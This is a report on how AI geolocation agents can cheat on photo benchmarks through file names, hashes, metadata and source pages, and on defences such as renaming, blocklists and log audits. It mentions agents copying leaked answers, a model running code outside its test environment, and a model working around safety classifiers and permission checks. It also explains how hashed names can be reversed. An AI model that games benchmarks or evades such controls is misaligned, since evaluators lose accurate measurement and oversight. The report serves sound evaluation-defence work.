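Geolocation systems have long used other photos of the same building. When Carnegie Mellon University announced the original IM2GPS system, Efros said the computer did not have to say what a photo showed, only "to find other photos that look like it". Vo and colleagues used a similar method but separated the training and test data by photographer. An agent on the open web has no such restriction. If it finds a second photo of the church that the same person took a minute later, that photo's coordinates may be almost as good as the answer.

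Testers can't always tell from the query alone whether a search was fair. They also need to consider what the search returned and what the agent used. If the photographer titled the photo with the bakery's name, a search for the name on the sign could return the test photo's own page. The agent would then have started with real visual evidence but still ended up with a leaked answer.

### Why the purpose has to come first

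Unless researchers state which ability they are testing before they see the results, the same results can support different claims. Suppose agent A locates 45 of 100 photos from visual clues and never opens a source page, while agent B locates 40 from visual clues and copies the locations of 10 others from source pages. A is better at locating photos from visual clues, but B finds more locations overall, so the developers of both agents can claim that theirs did better.

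If the prompt only asks where a photo was taken, a model that opens the photo's Flickr page hasn't broken any stated rule. Hamin and Edelman argue that the measurement is still invalid if the solution goes against the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. They advise evaluators to put clear rules in the task prompt and to agree on what agents may and may not do in each benchmark.

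A geolocation test could allow searches for signs, businesses and buildings but exclude the test photo's own page and any copy of it. A test of image tracing would need to allow the source page. Researchers interested in both abilities can run the same photos twice, once under each rule, and report two scores.

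## Renaming, hashing and stripping metadata

The simplest defence against the file-name shortcut is to rename the test photos. Before running SpotAgent on Im2GPS3k, Jia and colleagues replaced all the original identifiers with "randomized hashes".

Another tester would need more detail to repeat the procedure. In the appendix on the renaming, Jia and colleagues do not explain how they made the hashes or whether they also removed EXIF data. They mention only Im2GPS3k, although they also tested SpotAgent on YFCC4k, whose photos come from Flickr too. They give no result with the original file names.

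The term "randomized hashes" is also ambiguous. An ordinary hash is not random, because a hash function always gives the same output for the same input. Jia and colleagues may mean random names that only look like hashes, or hashes that depend on a random secret. One image in their sample training data has a name beginning `5dabcda6-94f2-474f-9cc2-c52466b2ae20`, which is in the format of a version 4 UUID, a standard type of random identifier. If they named the Im2GPS3k photos the same way, the new names do not depend on the old ones.

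The renaming method probably made little difference for SpotAgent, because the agent has no code tool for reversing a hash and can't search with an image. Any new name would work as long as no web page lists it. The method matters much more for an agent that can run code and open web pages, because it has more ways to get around a new name.

### Four kinds of new name

People use the word "hashing" for at least four ways of making a new file name.

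| New name | How the tester makes it | Who can link it to the old name |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | Draws it at random | Anyone who has the mapping file, a list that pairs old and new names |
| Plain cryptographic hash of the old name | Puts the old name through a public function such as MD5 or SHA-256 | Anyone who can guess the old name or find it in a list |
| Keyed hash of the old name | Puts the old name and a secret key through such a function | Anyone who has the key and can guess or find the old name |
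| Hash of the file's contents | Puts the bytes of the image file through a public function | Anyone who has an identical copy of the file |

The four can look the same. An MD5 hash is usually written as 32 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, and a random identifier can have the same form. A reader who sees only the new names can't tell how much protection they give.

A random identifier is the safest choice because nobody can calculate the old name from it. A keyed hash is nearly as safe if the key is long and stays secret. A key of 128 random bits has 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible values, far too many to try. A keyed hash also lets the tester recompute the new names from the old ones at any time, with only one short key to protect. But a tester who leaves the key in a published script exposes every name.

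### Reversing a plain hash

Cryptographic hash functions are one-way, so there is no practical way to calculate the input from the output. This doesn't protect the input when there are few possibilities, because an attacker can hash them all and see which one matches.

New York City's taxi commission made this mistake when it released records of more than 173 million taxi trips. Officials had replaced each driver's licence number and each taxi's number with its MD5 hash. A Reddit user noticed that one driver seemed to be doing an implausible amount of business. Pandurangan, a software developer, recognised that driver's code as the MD5 hash of the character "0", so the entry was probably a data error. The match also showed how officials had made the other codes.

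There are only about 3 million possible licence numbers and 19 million possible taxi numbers. Pandurangan hashed all 22 million in under two minutes, then used about ten computers to restore the original numbers throughout the dataset within an hour. In Northeastern University's *Project 4*, a student exercise, the same attack takes less than three minutes of computing time on a laptop. According to the exercise, the city has withdrawn the old files and now publishes trip records without the hashed columns.

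Schneier (2014), in *Risks of Not Understanding a One-Way Function*, blames the lack of a salt, a long random string that the officials could have added to each number before hashing it. But a salt protects such short numbers only if it stays secret, because an attacker who knows it can add it to every guess. One reader similarly commented under Schneier's post that a salt would only have slowed the attack. A long, secret salt serves the same purpose as the key in a keyed hash.

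The same attack works on Flickr photo numbers. Suppose a tester names each photo with the MD5 hash of its number, and the numbers have at most 11 digits. There are then 100 billion possible inputs. Pandurangan's 22 million hashes in two minutes come to about 183,000 per second, and at that speed

100,000,000,000 / 183,000 ≈ 546,000 seconds ≈ 6.3 days

A high-end graphics card from 2025 can compute more than 200 billion MD5 hashes per second, so it could try every number in about half a second. The stronger SHA-256 would take only about four seconds. One pass is enough for the whole benchmark, because the attacker can compare each result with all the file names at once.

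Hashing the complete old file name looks much safer. In the invented name `100200300_0a1b2c3d4e_50_11112222@N00`, the secret code after the photo number has ten characters, each with 16 possible values, so every photo number has about 1.1 trillion possible codes. Even if the attacker already knew the rest of the name, the same graphics card would need more than 15,000 years to try every combination of photo number and code.

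For Im2GPS3k, however, the attacker doesn't have to guess, because the coordinate files linked from Müller-Budack and colleagues' project page contain the original name of every photo. An attacker can hash those 2,997 names in a fraction of a second and match the hashes to the test files, and so could an agent with a code tool and internet access. A plain hash of the original name therefore gives a public benchmark very little protection, however long the names are.

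### The public hashes of YFCC100M

An attacker may not need to compute any hashes to identify photos from YFCC100M. Thomee and colleagues computed the MD5 hash of every photo number and, in the notes that accompany the dataset, ask researchers who publish annotations to list the hashes instead of the numbers, as "a layer of indirection". The dataset's metadata file lists each hash next to the photo's number, so the hashes hide the photos only from people who don't have the file.

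The full metadata requires a data-sharing agreement, but OpenAI's *The YFCC100M Subset* links to an openly available list of photo numbers and hashes for 14,829,396 images, about 15% of the dataset. If the list covered the same share of YFCC4k, it would include about 680 of the 4,536 photos. The actual share may differ because OpenAI selected images with English titles or descriptions rather than a random sample.

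A public copy of the YFCC100M images also uses the hashes as file names. It stores photo 29060, for example, as `41dd8720fc6b7ffac962e3121dab33.jpg`. A dataset on Hugging Face, *tmp pmd synthetic testing*, has a record containing this file name, the photo's title, its Flickr address and tags that include "alberta", "edmonton" and "st albert". If a tester used photos from the public copy, their file names would look anonymous, but an agent could search for one and find a record like this if the search engine had indexed it. The agent would then have a city in Canada without reversing any hash.

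The file name has 30 characters instead of the usual 32. Three of the six sample hashes in the notes by Thomee and colleagues are also one or two characters short, probably because their software dropped some zeros. An attacker would have to drop the same zeros when computing the hashes from scratch, but not when using the public list.

### Hashes of a file's contents

A content hash identifies a file by its bytes instead of its name. Software providers commonly publish a program's hash so that people who download it can check their copy, as Freeman, Bott and colleagues (2025) describe in *Linking Multi-Site Sex Ad Data at the Individual Level*. Each user runs the same hash function on the download and compares the result with the published hash. A different result may mean that the file is corrupt.

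Renaming a public image to a hash of its contents doesn't hide its original name, because anyone with the same file can compute the same hash. An attacker could download Im2GPS3k, hash each file, and list each hash with the file's original name. If a tester had renamed the images this way, the list would reveal all the original names.

The attack could also work on photos with random names if the tester has left the files themselves unaltered. An agent could compute the content hash of its test photo, look for the same hash in a public copy of the benchmark, read the original name there and find the coordinates. This is hypothetical, and it requires a model that has the file, can run code and can download the benchmark.

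### Perceptual hashes find duplicates

A perceptual hash should stay almost the same as long as the picture looks the same, whereas even a small change to the file produces a completely different cryptographic hash. Freeman and colleagues use perceptual hashes to link advertisements that reuse a picture, even if someone has cropped or compressed it.

A simple method shrinks the picture to a grid of grey squares, then writes 1 for each square that is brighter than average and 0 for each of the others. This invented example uses a grid of 16 squares:

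| Picture | Perceptual hash | Digits that differ from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1100 1010 0111 0001 | – |
| Compressed copy | 1100 1010 0111 0011 | 1 |
| Unrelated photo | 0101 1100 1010 0110 | 10 |

A program would treat the compressed copy as a duplicate and the unrelated photo as a different picture. *VisuLogic* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used perceptual hashing this way to remove similar-looking images from a benchmark of 1,000 visual reasoning questions.

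A perceptual hash would be a particularly poor choice for a new file name, because anyone with a copy of the picture could compute roughly the same hash, even from a smaller or compressed version.

### A full procedure

A tester who wants to remove every link except the picture itself has to change more than the file name. The steps below assume the agent may be able to run code and use the web.

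1. Draw a random name for each photo, for example 32 characters from the operating system's secure random number generator. Shuffle the photos so that their order doesn't match the original list.
2. Save the old names, new names and correct answers in a private mapping file that the agent can't open.
3. Remove EXIF data and all other embedded tags, including captions and keywords. Rotate the picture first if its orientation depends on a tag.
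4. Re-encode the image by opening it and saving the pixels as a new file, without copying any metadata from the old one.
5. Replace the old names, web addresses and folder paths wherever the model could see them, including in prompts, tool outputs and error messages.
6. Check that every photo opens, has a unique name and belongs to the right answer, and that no old name or embedded tag is left. Record a content hash of each new file so that later tests can confirm they use the same images.

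For the invented Flickr photo above, the agent might receive `7be1d04c9a2f4e6688c35d1fa07b92e4.jpg` and return coordinates. The marking software would then look up the correct location in the mapping file, which stays outside the agent's environment.

### Random names and the mapping file

A name can look random and still be reproducible. Many programs generate random numbers from a seed, a starting value that always leads to the same sequence. If a tester publishes the code with its seed, anyone can run it on the original list and get the same new names. Using the operating system's secure generator to create the names avoids this problem.

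Alam, Syfullah and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal examination answer data*, used random names to protect students' privacy. Their dataset has 485 scanned exam answers from 415 students, each with a record of the question and the marks. They gave the records shuffled numbers from 0 to 484 and the scans random file names, updating each record when they renamed its file.

The shuffling matters because files numbered in their original order can be matched to their old names. If a tester renamed the Im2GPS3k photos from 0001 to 2997 without shuffling them, someone could compare the new list with a public one and find each photo's location.

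Alam and colleagues then checked that all 485 numbers and file names were unique, that each record pointed to one scan, and that the scan existed. Even a careful random procedure needs such a check. With random names of only eight characters from 0–9 and a–f, the chance that at least two of 2,997 photos get the same name is about

(2,997 × 2,996 / 2) / 16⁸ ≈ 0.1%

If two photos were given the same new name, one could overwrite the other. With 32-character names the chance of this is negligible, but a programming mistake could still attach the wrong answer to a photo. If the answers shifted by one row, a model could locate every photo correctly and still score close to zero. Comparing perceptual hashes of the old and new images would catch such mistakes, because each new image should match the original listed beside it.

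The mapping file is as sensitive as the answers. An agent could find it in the same folder as the photos or in a public code repository. The tester should still keep it, because the tester needs it for marking and for checking later whether a search returned a photo's own page.

Photo credits can also reveal which original each renamed file came from. The licences for photos in YFCC100M require users to credit the photographer. A credits page that listed each new file name next to a photographer and a Flickr address would undo the renaming. Listing the credits in a different order, without the new names, would avoid this.

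### Embedded data

Removing only the GPS coordinates is not enough, because other tags can identify a photo. Thomee and colleagues provide a file of EXIF data from the original YFCC100M photos, listed by photo number. If a test photo kept its exact time, camera model and focal length, these could be enough to find its row and number. Another of their files gives the neighbourhood, town or country for photos with coordinates.

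In *Where on Earth?*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed embedded data from EarthWhere, a geolocation benchmark for models with optional web search. The benchmark includes 310 street-level questions based on online videos (188 from Bilibili and 122 from YouTube) that show someone working out where a picture was taken. Annotators captured one frame from each video as the test image, without the original's EXIF data or other metadata. Qian and colleagues present this as a privacy measure.

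Capturing a frame also produces a new file, so its content hash would not match the original photo's. But the source video is still online, and Qian and colleagues selected only videos that reveal the location. A model that found the video could read or hear the answer without using the file's metadata.

The scores do not suggest that models often found the source videos on Bilibili. On the 47 Bilibili questions with coordinates as answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 3 images within 1 km of the correct location with web search and 1 without it. A model that regularly found the videos should have done much better. On the YouTube questions, search raised o4-mini's accuracy at 1 km from 27% to 53%. That increase could have come from searching for ordinary clues such as shop names or from finding the source videos.

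Some of the frames probably also contain text added to the picture. In their prompt for extracting clues, Qian and colleagues tell the model to ignore "the caption and watermark". Removing EXIF data doesn't remove this text, which is part of the image, so a channel's name in a corner could still give a model a useful search term.

### Re-encoding the image

Re-encoding an image changes the file's bytes, so its content hash no longer matches that of the public copy. A lossless format such as PNG keeps every pixel the same, so an agent could still compare the pixels of the two files. Saving the photo as a JPEG or resizing it slightly changes the pixels and prevents an exact match.

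These changes do not prevent an approximate match. An agent with a code tool could download the public benchmark, compute a perceptual hash for each photo, and find the one closest to the test photo. Heavy blurring or cropping might make this harder, but it could also remove the signs and buildings that the model needs, so the test would measure performance on damaged photos.

Re-encoding can also lower the score slightly if it blurs small text. For a fair comparison, every model should receive the same new files, and the tester should not compare their scores directly with results on the originals.

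### Web addresses, paths and checks on delivery

After a file is renamed, its old name can still reach the model through a web address or folder path. A tool can also reveal it later, for example by saving an enlarged region as `100200300_crop.jpg` or by printing the original path in an error message.

In *SWE-PolyVision*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced web addresses with local file names in a benchmark of 92 software-repair tasks. The tasks come from bug reports on public coding projects, and each includes at least two images or videos. In one example, the addresses of four screenshots became `001.png` to `004.png`. Wu and colleagues kept a list that links each local name to its source, and recorded the SHA-256 hash, size and type of every file.

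These records let them check what the model received. Before a model with image input starts a task, their software checks the images in the request against the list, including their number, order, names and hashes. For the four models they report, between 83.7% and 85.9% of tasks have a record of passing this check. In the other cases, either the run failed before the check confirmed delivery or the audit rejected the run. Without such a check, a tester might attribute a wrong answer to poor vision when the model never received the picture.

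Wu and colleagues designed this procedure to make the tests reproducible, and it does little to hide the sources. They left the image bytes unchanged, and their published records list the hashes with each task's project and bug report. Anyone with one of the images could compute its hash and find the report. The model also receives the text of the bug report, which it could search for if it had web access.

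A task's name can also be an identifier. One of the 92 tasks has 12850 in its name, which is also the number of the proposed code change that contains the developers' fix. If a tester used that name for the agent's working folder, the agent could use the number to look up the fix, even if the image addresses had been replaced.

### Links that remain in the picture

The full procedure removes identifiers around the picture, but the picture still has to be recognisable. Pandurangan makes a similar point about the taxi records, where random numbers would have hidden the licences but other details could still have helped someone identify people.

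Once a test photo has been renamed and stripped of metadata, reverse image search is the most direct remaining way to trace it to its source. Visible watermarks can also reveal the source. The tester can crop or blur them, but this alters the picture and may hide real evidence. Renaming files was not enough for Alam and colleagues, because some of their scans still show students' names, ID numbers or university logos. They therefore limit access to approved researchers.

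Renaming a file also makes no difference if the model memorized the picture itself during training. It would help only if the model had learned to associate the old file name or photo number with a place.

The table lists what each step closes and what it leaves open.

| Step | Leak it closes | Leaks it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Random names in shuffled order | Text search for the old file name, photo number or user ID | Embedded tags, comparison with public copies, image search |
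| Private mapping file | The agent opening the list of old names and answers | Anyone rebuilding the list by comparing the pictures |
| Removal of embedded data | GPS coordinates, captions and camera details that code can read | Visible captions and watermarks |
| Re-encoding | Exact matches by content hash, and by pixels if these also change | Approximate matches by perceptual hash or image search |
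| Replacement of addresses and paths | Old names in prompts, folders and tool outputs | Searches for the wording of the question or for text in the picture |
| Integrity check | Leftover names and tags, missing images and mismatched answers | Links that the tester didn't think to check |
| All six steps together | Identifiers and metadata outside the picture | Image search, visible watermarks and memorised images |

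## Limiting what the search tool can return

Because renaming files and removing metadata don't prevent image search, testers may also need to control the search. They can block certain pages, replace the web with a fixed collection of pages, use unpublished photos, or tell the model not to search for the image.

### How a blocklist works

A blocklist is a list of sites or pages that the search tool may not return during a test. The AI company Anthropic uses one when its Claude models take Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) with web access. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was released in February 2026, and its *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests, lists 27 blocked patterns. These cover either whole sites, such as Hugging Face and the homework site Course Hero, or single pages, such as one Hacker News thread.

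The software removes forward slashes from each web address and pattern, converts them to lower case, and blocks any address that contains one of the patterns. The list of blocked patterns applies both to search results and to pages the model tries to open. An image test needs both checks because the title of a search result can name the place.

This kind of matching is easy to run, but it blocks some unrelated pages. The pattern `hf.co`, a short address for Hugging Face, also matches any site whose address ends in "hf.com". To block the site of Scale AI, one of the makers of HLE, Anthropic used two longer patterns that match the company's own site but not, for example, a site called "grayscale".

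### Anthropic's corrections for BrowseComp

A blocklist covers only the leaks someone has already found. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered Sonnet 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions about hard-to-find information on the open web. An improved check had found more "unintended solutions" than the original one. Anthropic made the same kind of correction for a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6.

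| Model and set-up | Answers newly flagged | What Anthropic did | Score before (%) | Score after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 9 | Marked them wrong | 74.72 | 74.01 |
| Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 11 | Reran them without the leaks; 5 still correct | 82.62 | 82.07 |
| Opus 4.6, one agent | 3 | Marked them wrong | 83.97 | 83.73 |
| Opus 4.6, several agents | 11 | Reran them without the leaks; 8 still correct | 86.81 | 86.57 |

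In the reruns, the two models together answered 13 of the 22 flagged questions correctly without the leaks. Marking every flagged answer wrong is therefore too harsh, and the corrected scores for the single agents are probably slightly low. The reruns also have some error, since an agent can fail a question the second time by chance.

The correction for Sonnet 4.6 is slightly inconsistent. If 5 of 11 answers stayed correct, the model lost six, which is 6/1,266 or 0.47 points, but its score fell by 0.55 points, which is seven answers. The Opus 4.6 figures are consistent, because three lost answers come to 0.24 points.

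The leaks that Anthropic found made little difference to the totals, though leaks could matter more in geolocation.

### Why the list keeps growing

The HLE list grew from 40 patterns in Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 to 73 in its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Many of the new entries block indirect routes to material that Anthropic had already tried to exclude. Seven are mirrors of Hugging Face, which offer the site's content at other addresses, and seven are addresses of a single web archive. The list also gained code search engines, Google Translate's page viewer and a service that fetches a page and returns its text.

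For BrowseComp, Anthropic also blocks any search result or page whose text contains "browsecomp". This catches copies at unknown addresses if they name the benchmark, but it also removes harmless news about it. The same method would not block a photo's source page on Flickr, which would not normally mention Im2GPS3k.

Testing can also create new pages for later agents to find. In *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*, a post quoted on the forum Tildes, Anthropic describes shopping sites that turn search queries into lasting public pages, even when they sell no matching product. If an agent combines several clues in a long query, a later agent may find the page and use them. The September HLE list blocks a group of pages on the shopping site AliExpress, possibly for this reason.

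### Restricting which pages an agent can open

In its September HLE tests, Anthropic also limited the tool that opens pages to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, for example in search results or as links on earlier pages. Anthropic made this change after finding that a model able to open any address could use public web services to run its own JavaScript outside the test environment and make arbitrary web requests.

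The same limit would hinder the file-name shortcut, because an agent that built a Flickr address from a file name could not open it until a search or a link had produced that address. The limit doesn't help against reverse image search, which can return the address itself.

Search and code remained useful under these restrictions. Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% on HLE with its tools and 60.9% without them.

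### Image tests without search

Anthropic describes no web search in its tests of image understanding. Sonnet 4.6 took three of these tests with only a cropping tool. Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1 could also run code in a container, an isolated computing environment that held the image file. The tests cover charts, documents and engineering drawings. CharXiv Reasoning, one of the tests, uses charts from research papers available online, so an agent with search might have found the paper a chart came from.

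Removing search takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but the test then can't measure how well a model combines looking at images with searching the web. Code in the container can also still read the image file's name and embedded data, or search the web itself if it has internet access.

HLE is an exception, because it includes some image questions and Anthropic runs it with search. Anthropic's blocklist for HLE targets pages that discuss the benchmark or give access to such pages, not the pages the images came from. An agent could still find an image's source by searching for text in the picture. A picture without text would be harder to trace, because the tools Anthropic lists don't include reverse image search.

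### A blocklist for Im2GPS3k

REVERSE suggests blocking Flickr, which would close the most direct route from an Im2GPS3k photo to its coordinates. The table shows what would happen if a tester blocked every address containing `flickr.com`.

| Where the location appears | Blocked? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The photo's Flickr page | Yes | The address contains the pattern |
| A copy of that page in the Wayback Machine | Yes | The archive's address includes the original one |
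| The same page, through a Flickr short link | Only if the software checks where the link leads | Short links use a different address |
| A copy in an archive that uses short codes | No | The code replaces the original address |
| A copy of the photo on Wikimedia Commons | No | It is on a different site |
| A researcher's file of correct coordinates | No | It is on a different site |

A date cutoff like the one Han and colleagues tried would not work here, because the photos' Flickr pages are older than the benchmark.

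Blocking all of Flickr also removes other people's photos of the same places, which are fair evidence. A narrower filter would block only the test photo's page. The tester's private mapping file contains the photo number, so for each question the software could block any address containing that number, along with the matching short link. The rest of Flickr would stay available, but that includes the photographer's other pictures from the same street.

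The search tool could also compare pictures instead of addresses, computing a perceptual hash for each image in the results and dropping any that nearly match the test photo. SnapBench's developers cleaned their fixed gallery this way. On the live web, the filter could catch a copy on any site, but it would miss heavily cropped copies and pages that give the coordinates without the picture. It might also remove another visitor's photo taken from the same spot.

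### Fixed search collections

BrowseComp-Plus, published in 2025, replaces the live web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents for 830 of the BrowseComp questions. The collection includes human-checked documents that support the answers, and others that look relevant but don't contain the answer. Every agent searches the same material, so later testers can repeat the conditions. The builders can also search the whole collection for leaks before the first run.

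A fixed collection lets testers change the search engine while keeping the documents the same. On BrowseComp-Plus, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions with a keyword search engine and 70.1% with one that compares embeddings. If two models used different search engines on the live web, testers could easily mistake a gap like this for a difference between the models.

The main drawback is a loss of realism, because the collection is tiny compared with the web and its builders chose the documents with the questions in mind. Replacing live material with a fixed copy can also change the scores. For Toolathlon, a set of 108 tasks in everyday software, Anthropic replaced live financial data and some other changing parts with an offline snapshot. It estimates that this raised its scores by about 3 points, equally for all the Claude models it reports. Those models can still be compared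 fairly with one another, but not with results from the original set-up.

Publishing a collection can also create leaks for tests on the live web. For example, Anthropic's BrowseComp blocklist for Sonnet 5 includes the BrowseComp-Plus paper.

An equivalent for photo geolocation would need:

- fair evidence for each photo, such as other pictures of the place, business listings and pages about local bus companies
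- misleading material, such as similar churches in other towns and other branches of the same shop
- an image search that accepts whole photos and crops, a text search, and a fixed map service for looking up coordinates
- no copies of the test photos, their source pages or other pictures that the photographers took on the same visit.

BrowseComp-Plus has about 120 documents per question. At that rate, a collection for the 2,997 photos in Im2GPS3k would need about 360,000 pages. Astruc reports that roughly one-third of the photos are non-localizable. There may be no fair evidence to include for those photos, so the builders might have to leave them out.

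Parts of such a collection already exist in the fixed photo databases that earlier geolocation systems searched. But an agent can't look up where a bakery is in a photo database, so someone would have to add the web pages and maps that make text search useful.

### New facts and new photos

LiveBrowseComp instead builds its questions on facts less than 90 days old. Few models will have been trained on such facts, and websites have had little time to copy the questions. This protection doesn't last long, so the makers have to keep writing new questions.

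The mathematics benchmark ArXivMath has the same problem. Its makers extract new problems each month from the abstracts of recent research papers. Anthropic tested Sonnet 5 on the April and May 2026 problems to avoid overlap with the model's training data. It tested Mythos 5.1 on the June problems, but that model's training data runs to June, so Anthropic could not rule out contamination.

New questions are better at preventing a model from recalling memorized answers than at preventing it from finding answers through search. The answers to the ArXivMath problems are in public abstracts, which an agent with web access might find on the day they appear. New photos that are already online, such as the 500 in the GEO-Detective study, have the same weakness.

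A new benchmark may also consist of old images. GeoVista, a geolocation agent with zoom and web search, was introduced in November 2025 with GeoBench, a test set of photos, panoramas and satellite images. Panoramas and satellite images usually come from services that have already published them. Many of EarthWhere's test images also came from material already online.

Only an unpublished photo has no source page to find. A tester could take the photos, record each position with a GPS receiver, and keep the photos and positions off the web. The tester could then let the agent use any search tool, including reverse image search with the whole photo. The agent could still find other people's pictures of the same buildings.

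This is expensive, so the test sets are likely to be small. If a model locates 25% of 200 photos, the standard error is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 200) ≈ 3.1 percentage points

compared with about 0.8 points for the 2,997 photos in Im2GPS3k. With 200 photos, a 5-point difference between two models could easily be chance. Photos from a few testers' home regions would also say little about performance elsewhere in the world.

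Outsiders can't check results on private photos, but publishing the photos would let models find them through search. One solution is for an independent organisation to test models on the private photos. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a similar test with the 120 private problems in Legal Agent Benchmark, a set of legal tasks for AI models.

### Telling the model not to look

The easiest defence is to tell the model which information it may not use. Kelsey Piper's prompt for o3, which Astral Codex Ten reprinted in 2025, includes the rule "No metadata peeking". It tells the model to work from the pixels and permitted web searches, and to report any accidental use of location hints such as EXIF data.

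Such a rule makes clear what counts as cheating, as Hamin and Edelman recommend. But it leaves the metadata in the file, where the model can still read it. A model could also follow the rule's wording but defeat its purpose. If it interprets "metadata" as only the tags inside the file, it may open the photo's Flickr page and read the caption.

A more precise instruction would forbid the model to use any page that contains the test photo. Even a model that follows instructions would have trouble with this rule, because it may not be able to tell that a search result contains the photo until it has read the title. By then it has read the place name, which it can't reliably ignore.

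Models also differ in how well they follow instructions. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints. But when Anthropic monitored internal use, it found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. These cases did not come from benchmark tests, so they don't show how often a model would break a rule about metadata.

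### Choosing between the defences

The table compares the defences for a geolocation test. Realism here means how closely the test resembles ordinary use of a model with web search.

| Defence | Realism | Repeatability | Upkeep | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | High | Low, because it depends on each model's obedience | Almost none | The answer stays within reach |
| Blocklist | Fairly high, but some useful pages disappear | Low, because the web and the search engine change | Constant | Copies at addresses not on the list |
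| No search | Low | High | Almost none | Embedded data, file names and memory |
| Fixed collection | Moderate | High | Heavy at first, then light | Leaks that the builders missed, and memory |
| Unpublished photos | High | Low on the live web | Constant, because each set is safe only while private | Small samples that outsiders can't check |

A tester who wants to use Im2GPS3k on the live web could combine these defences by stating the rule in the prompt, blocking each photo's own page, and filtering out near-identical pictures. This would keep most fair evidence available, but the results could still change from month to month. A fixed collection is better for comparing a model released this year with one released next year. Unpublished photos are best for finding out how a model would perform on pictures from a user's own phone.

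## How to tell whether a score came from looking at the image

A benchmark score counts correct answers but doesn't show how the model reached them, so a tester needs extra runs to find out. The most direct check for the file-name shortcut is to run the same model on the same photos four times, once for each combination of original or random file names and web search on or off. The SpotAgent and REVERSE papers report no such test.

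### Four runs of the same photos

These invented results show the share of photos that a model places within 1 km:

| File names | Search on (%) | Search off (%) | Gain from search (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.0 | 12.5 | 4.5 |
| Random | 14.5 | 12.0 | 2.5 |

Search adds 4.5 points with the original file names and 2.5 points with random ones. The 2.0-point difference, which is the interaction between names and search, estimates how much the model gained by searching for the names.

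Comparing only two of these runs would give a less precise answer. Comparing search on with search off under the original names would also count gains from legitimate finds, such as the address of a shop in the photo. Comparing original with random names while search is on would also count gains from names that help without a search, for example because they contain the name of a city. In the example, the names add 0.5 points even with search off. The interaction subtracts both effects.

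It also removes most of the effect of memorised photos, because a model that remembers a photo can answer correctly in all four runs.

Source pages that the agent finds through reverse image search also cancel out, because it can find them with either file name, so an interaction of zero doesn't rule out copying. To measure copying through image search, the tester needs a fifth run with random names, search on and a filter that removes each photo's own page and near-identical pictures from the results. The drop in score from the unfiltered run would estimate what those pages contributed, although the filter may also remove some fair evidence.

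The test only works if the original file names reach the model. A quick first check is to give the model a file name and the search tool but no picture. If it can locate photos this way, the file names reveal answers. In the runs without search, the tester also has to cut off internet access for any code the model writes.

All four runs need the same prompt because small changes in wording can change the score more than a leak does. Jia and colleagues measured 3.97% accuracy at 1 km for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, SpotAgent's base model, while an earlier paper reported 8.58% for the same model. They attribute such differences to the model's sensitivity to prompts. The 4.6-point gap between the two results is more than twice the leak in the example, so a reader could not detect the shortcut by comparing scores from different papers.

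### Comparing the answers photo by photo

All four runs use the same photos, so the tester can calculate the interaction for each photo and then average it. If a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, the value for one photo is

D = (original names, search on − original names, search off) − (random names, search on − random names, search off)

If the model locates a photo only when it has both the original file name and search, D = (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1. If the photo shows a readable shop sign and the model locates it whenever it can search, D = (1 − 0) − (1 − 0) = 0. D can also be negative, mostly because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs.

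Suppose D is 1 for 240 of the 2,997 photos in Im2GPS3k, −1 for 180 and 0 for the rest. The average is 60/2,997, or 2.0 points. The standard error, which measures the typical size of a chance error, is the standard deviation of D divided by the square root of the number of photos:

0.374 / √2,997 ≈ 0.68 points

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 3.3 points, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. If the tester had treated the four scores as coming from four separate sets of photos, the standard error would have been about 1.27 points, and the same result would have been inconclusive.

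Repeating each run several times and averaging the answers reduces the error further. If some photographers have several photos in the test, the tester should treat each photographer's photos as a group, because finding one Flickr account could reveal the answers for all of them.

### Searching the logs

The four runs estimate the total effect of the names but don't show which photos the model looked up. The trajectories can show this. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-step audit for text benchmarks. A program first flags any search query or page request that contains a suspicious string, such as "browsecomp" or "huggingface". A language model then checks whether the returned content closely matches the test question. A trajectory is labelled as external leakage only if both checks are positive, so a page that merely mentions the benchmark doesn't count. This kind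 of audit cannot find answers the model memorised in training, which the paper calls internal leakage.

They also report accuracy on the leaked questions before and after blocking the sources. The caption to their results defines the leakage rate as the share of trajectories *attempting* to reach benchmark material, which is broader than the definition in their text. An attempt can fail, so an audit should count attempts and successful look-ups separately.

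For photos, the program has to search for each photo's old file name, Flickr number and user ID, which are in the tester's mapping file. It should also look for the short link calculated from the Flickr number. It can use perceptual hashes to compare the pictures in the search results with the test photo. The table shows how strong each kind of evidence would be.

| What the log contains | What it indicates |
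|---|---|
| A query, page request or line of code with one of the photo's identifiers | The model tried the file-name shortcut |
| The photo's own page or a near-identical picture in the search results | The search found the source, or a copy |
| A place name or coordinates in the text returned with it | The answer was available to the model |
| A change in the model's guess to that place straight afterwards | The model probably used it |

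A final answer that matches the photo's recorded coordinates to four or more decimal places was probably copied, because 0.0001 degrees of latitude is only about 11 metres. A model that recognises a monument and looks up its position would normally be further off, because the photographer stood somewhere else.

A tester can also have a language model read the logs. In tests of Claude Mythos Preview on Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 review every transcript for answers retrieved from sources about the benchmark, and marked confirmed cases wrong. For a photo benchmark, rerunning every flagged photo with its source blocked, including photos the model got wrong, would be more informative than marking answers wrong. Rerunning some unflagged photos too would show how often answers change by chance.

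An audit can catch leaks too small to show up in the scores. If a model looked up 1% of the photos in Im2GPS3k, random variation could easily hide the effect on accuracy, but about 30 trajectories would contain the evidence. However, an audit only covers what the software records, so it would miss a web request made by code the model ran if the log kept only the code's final output.

### How much looking up answers raises a score

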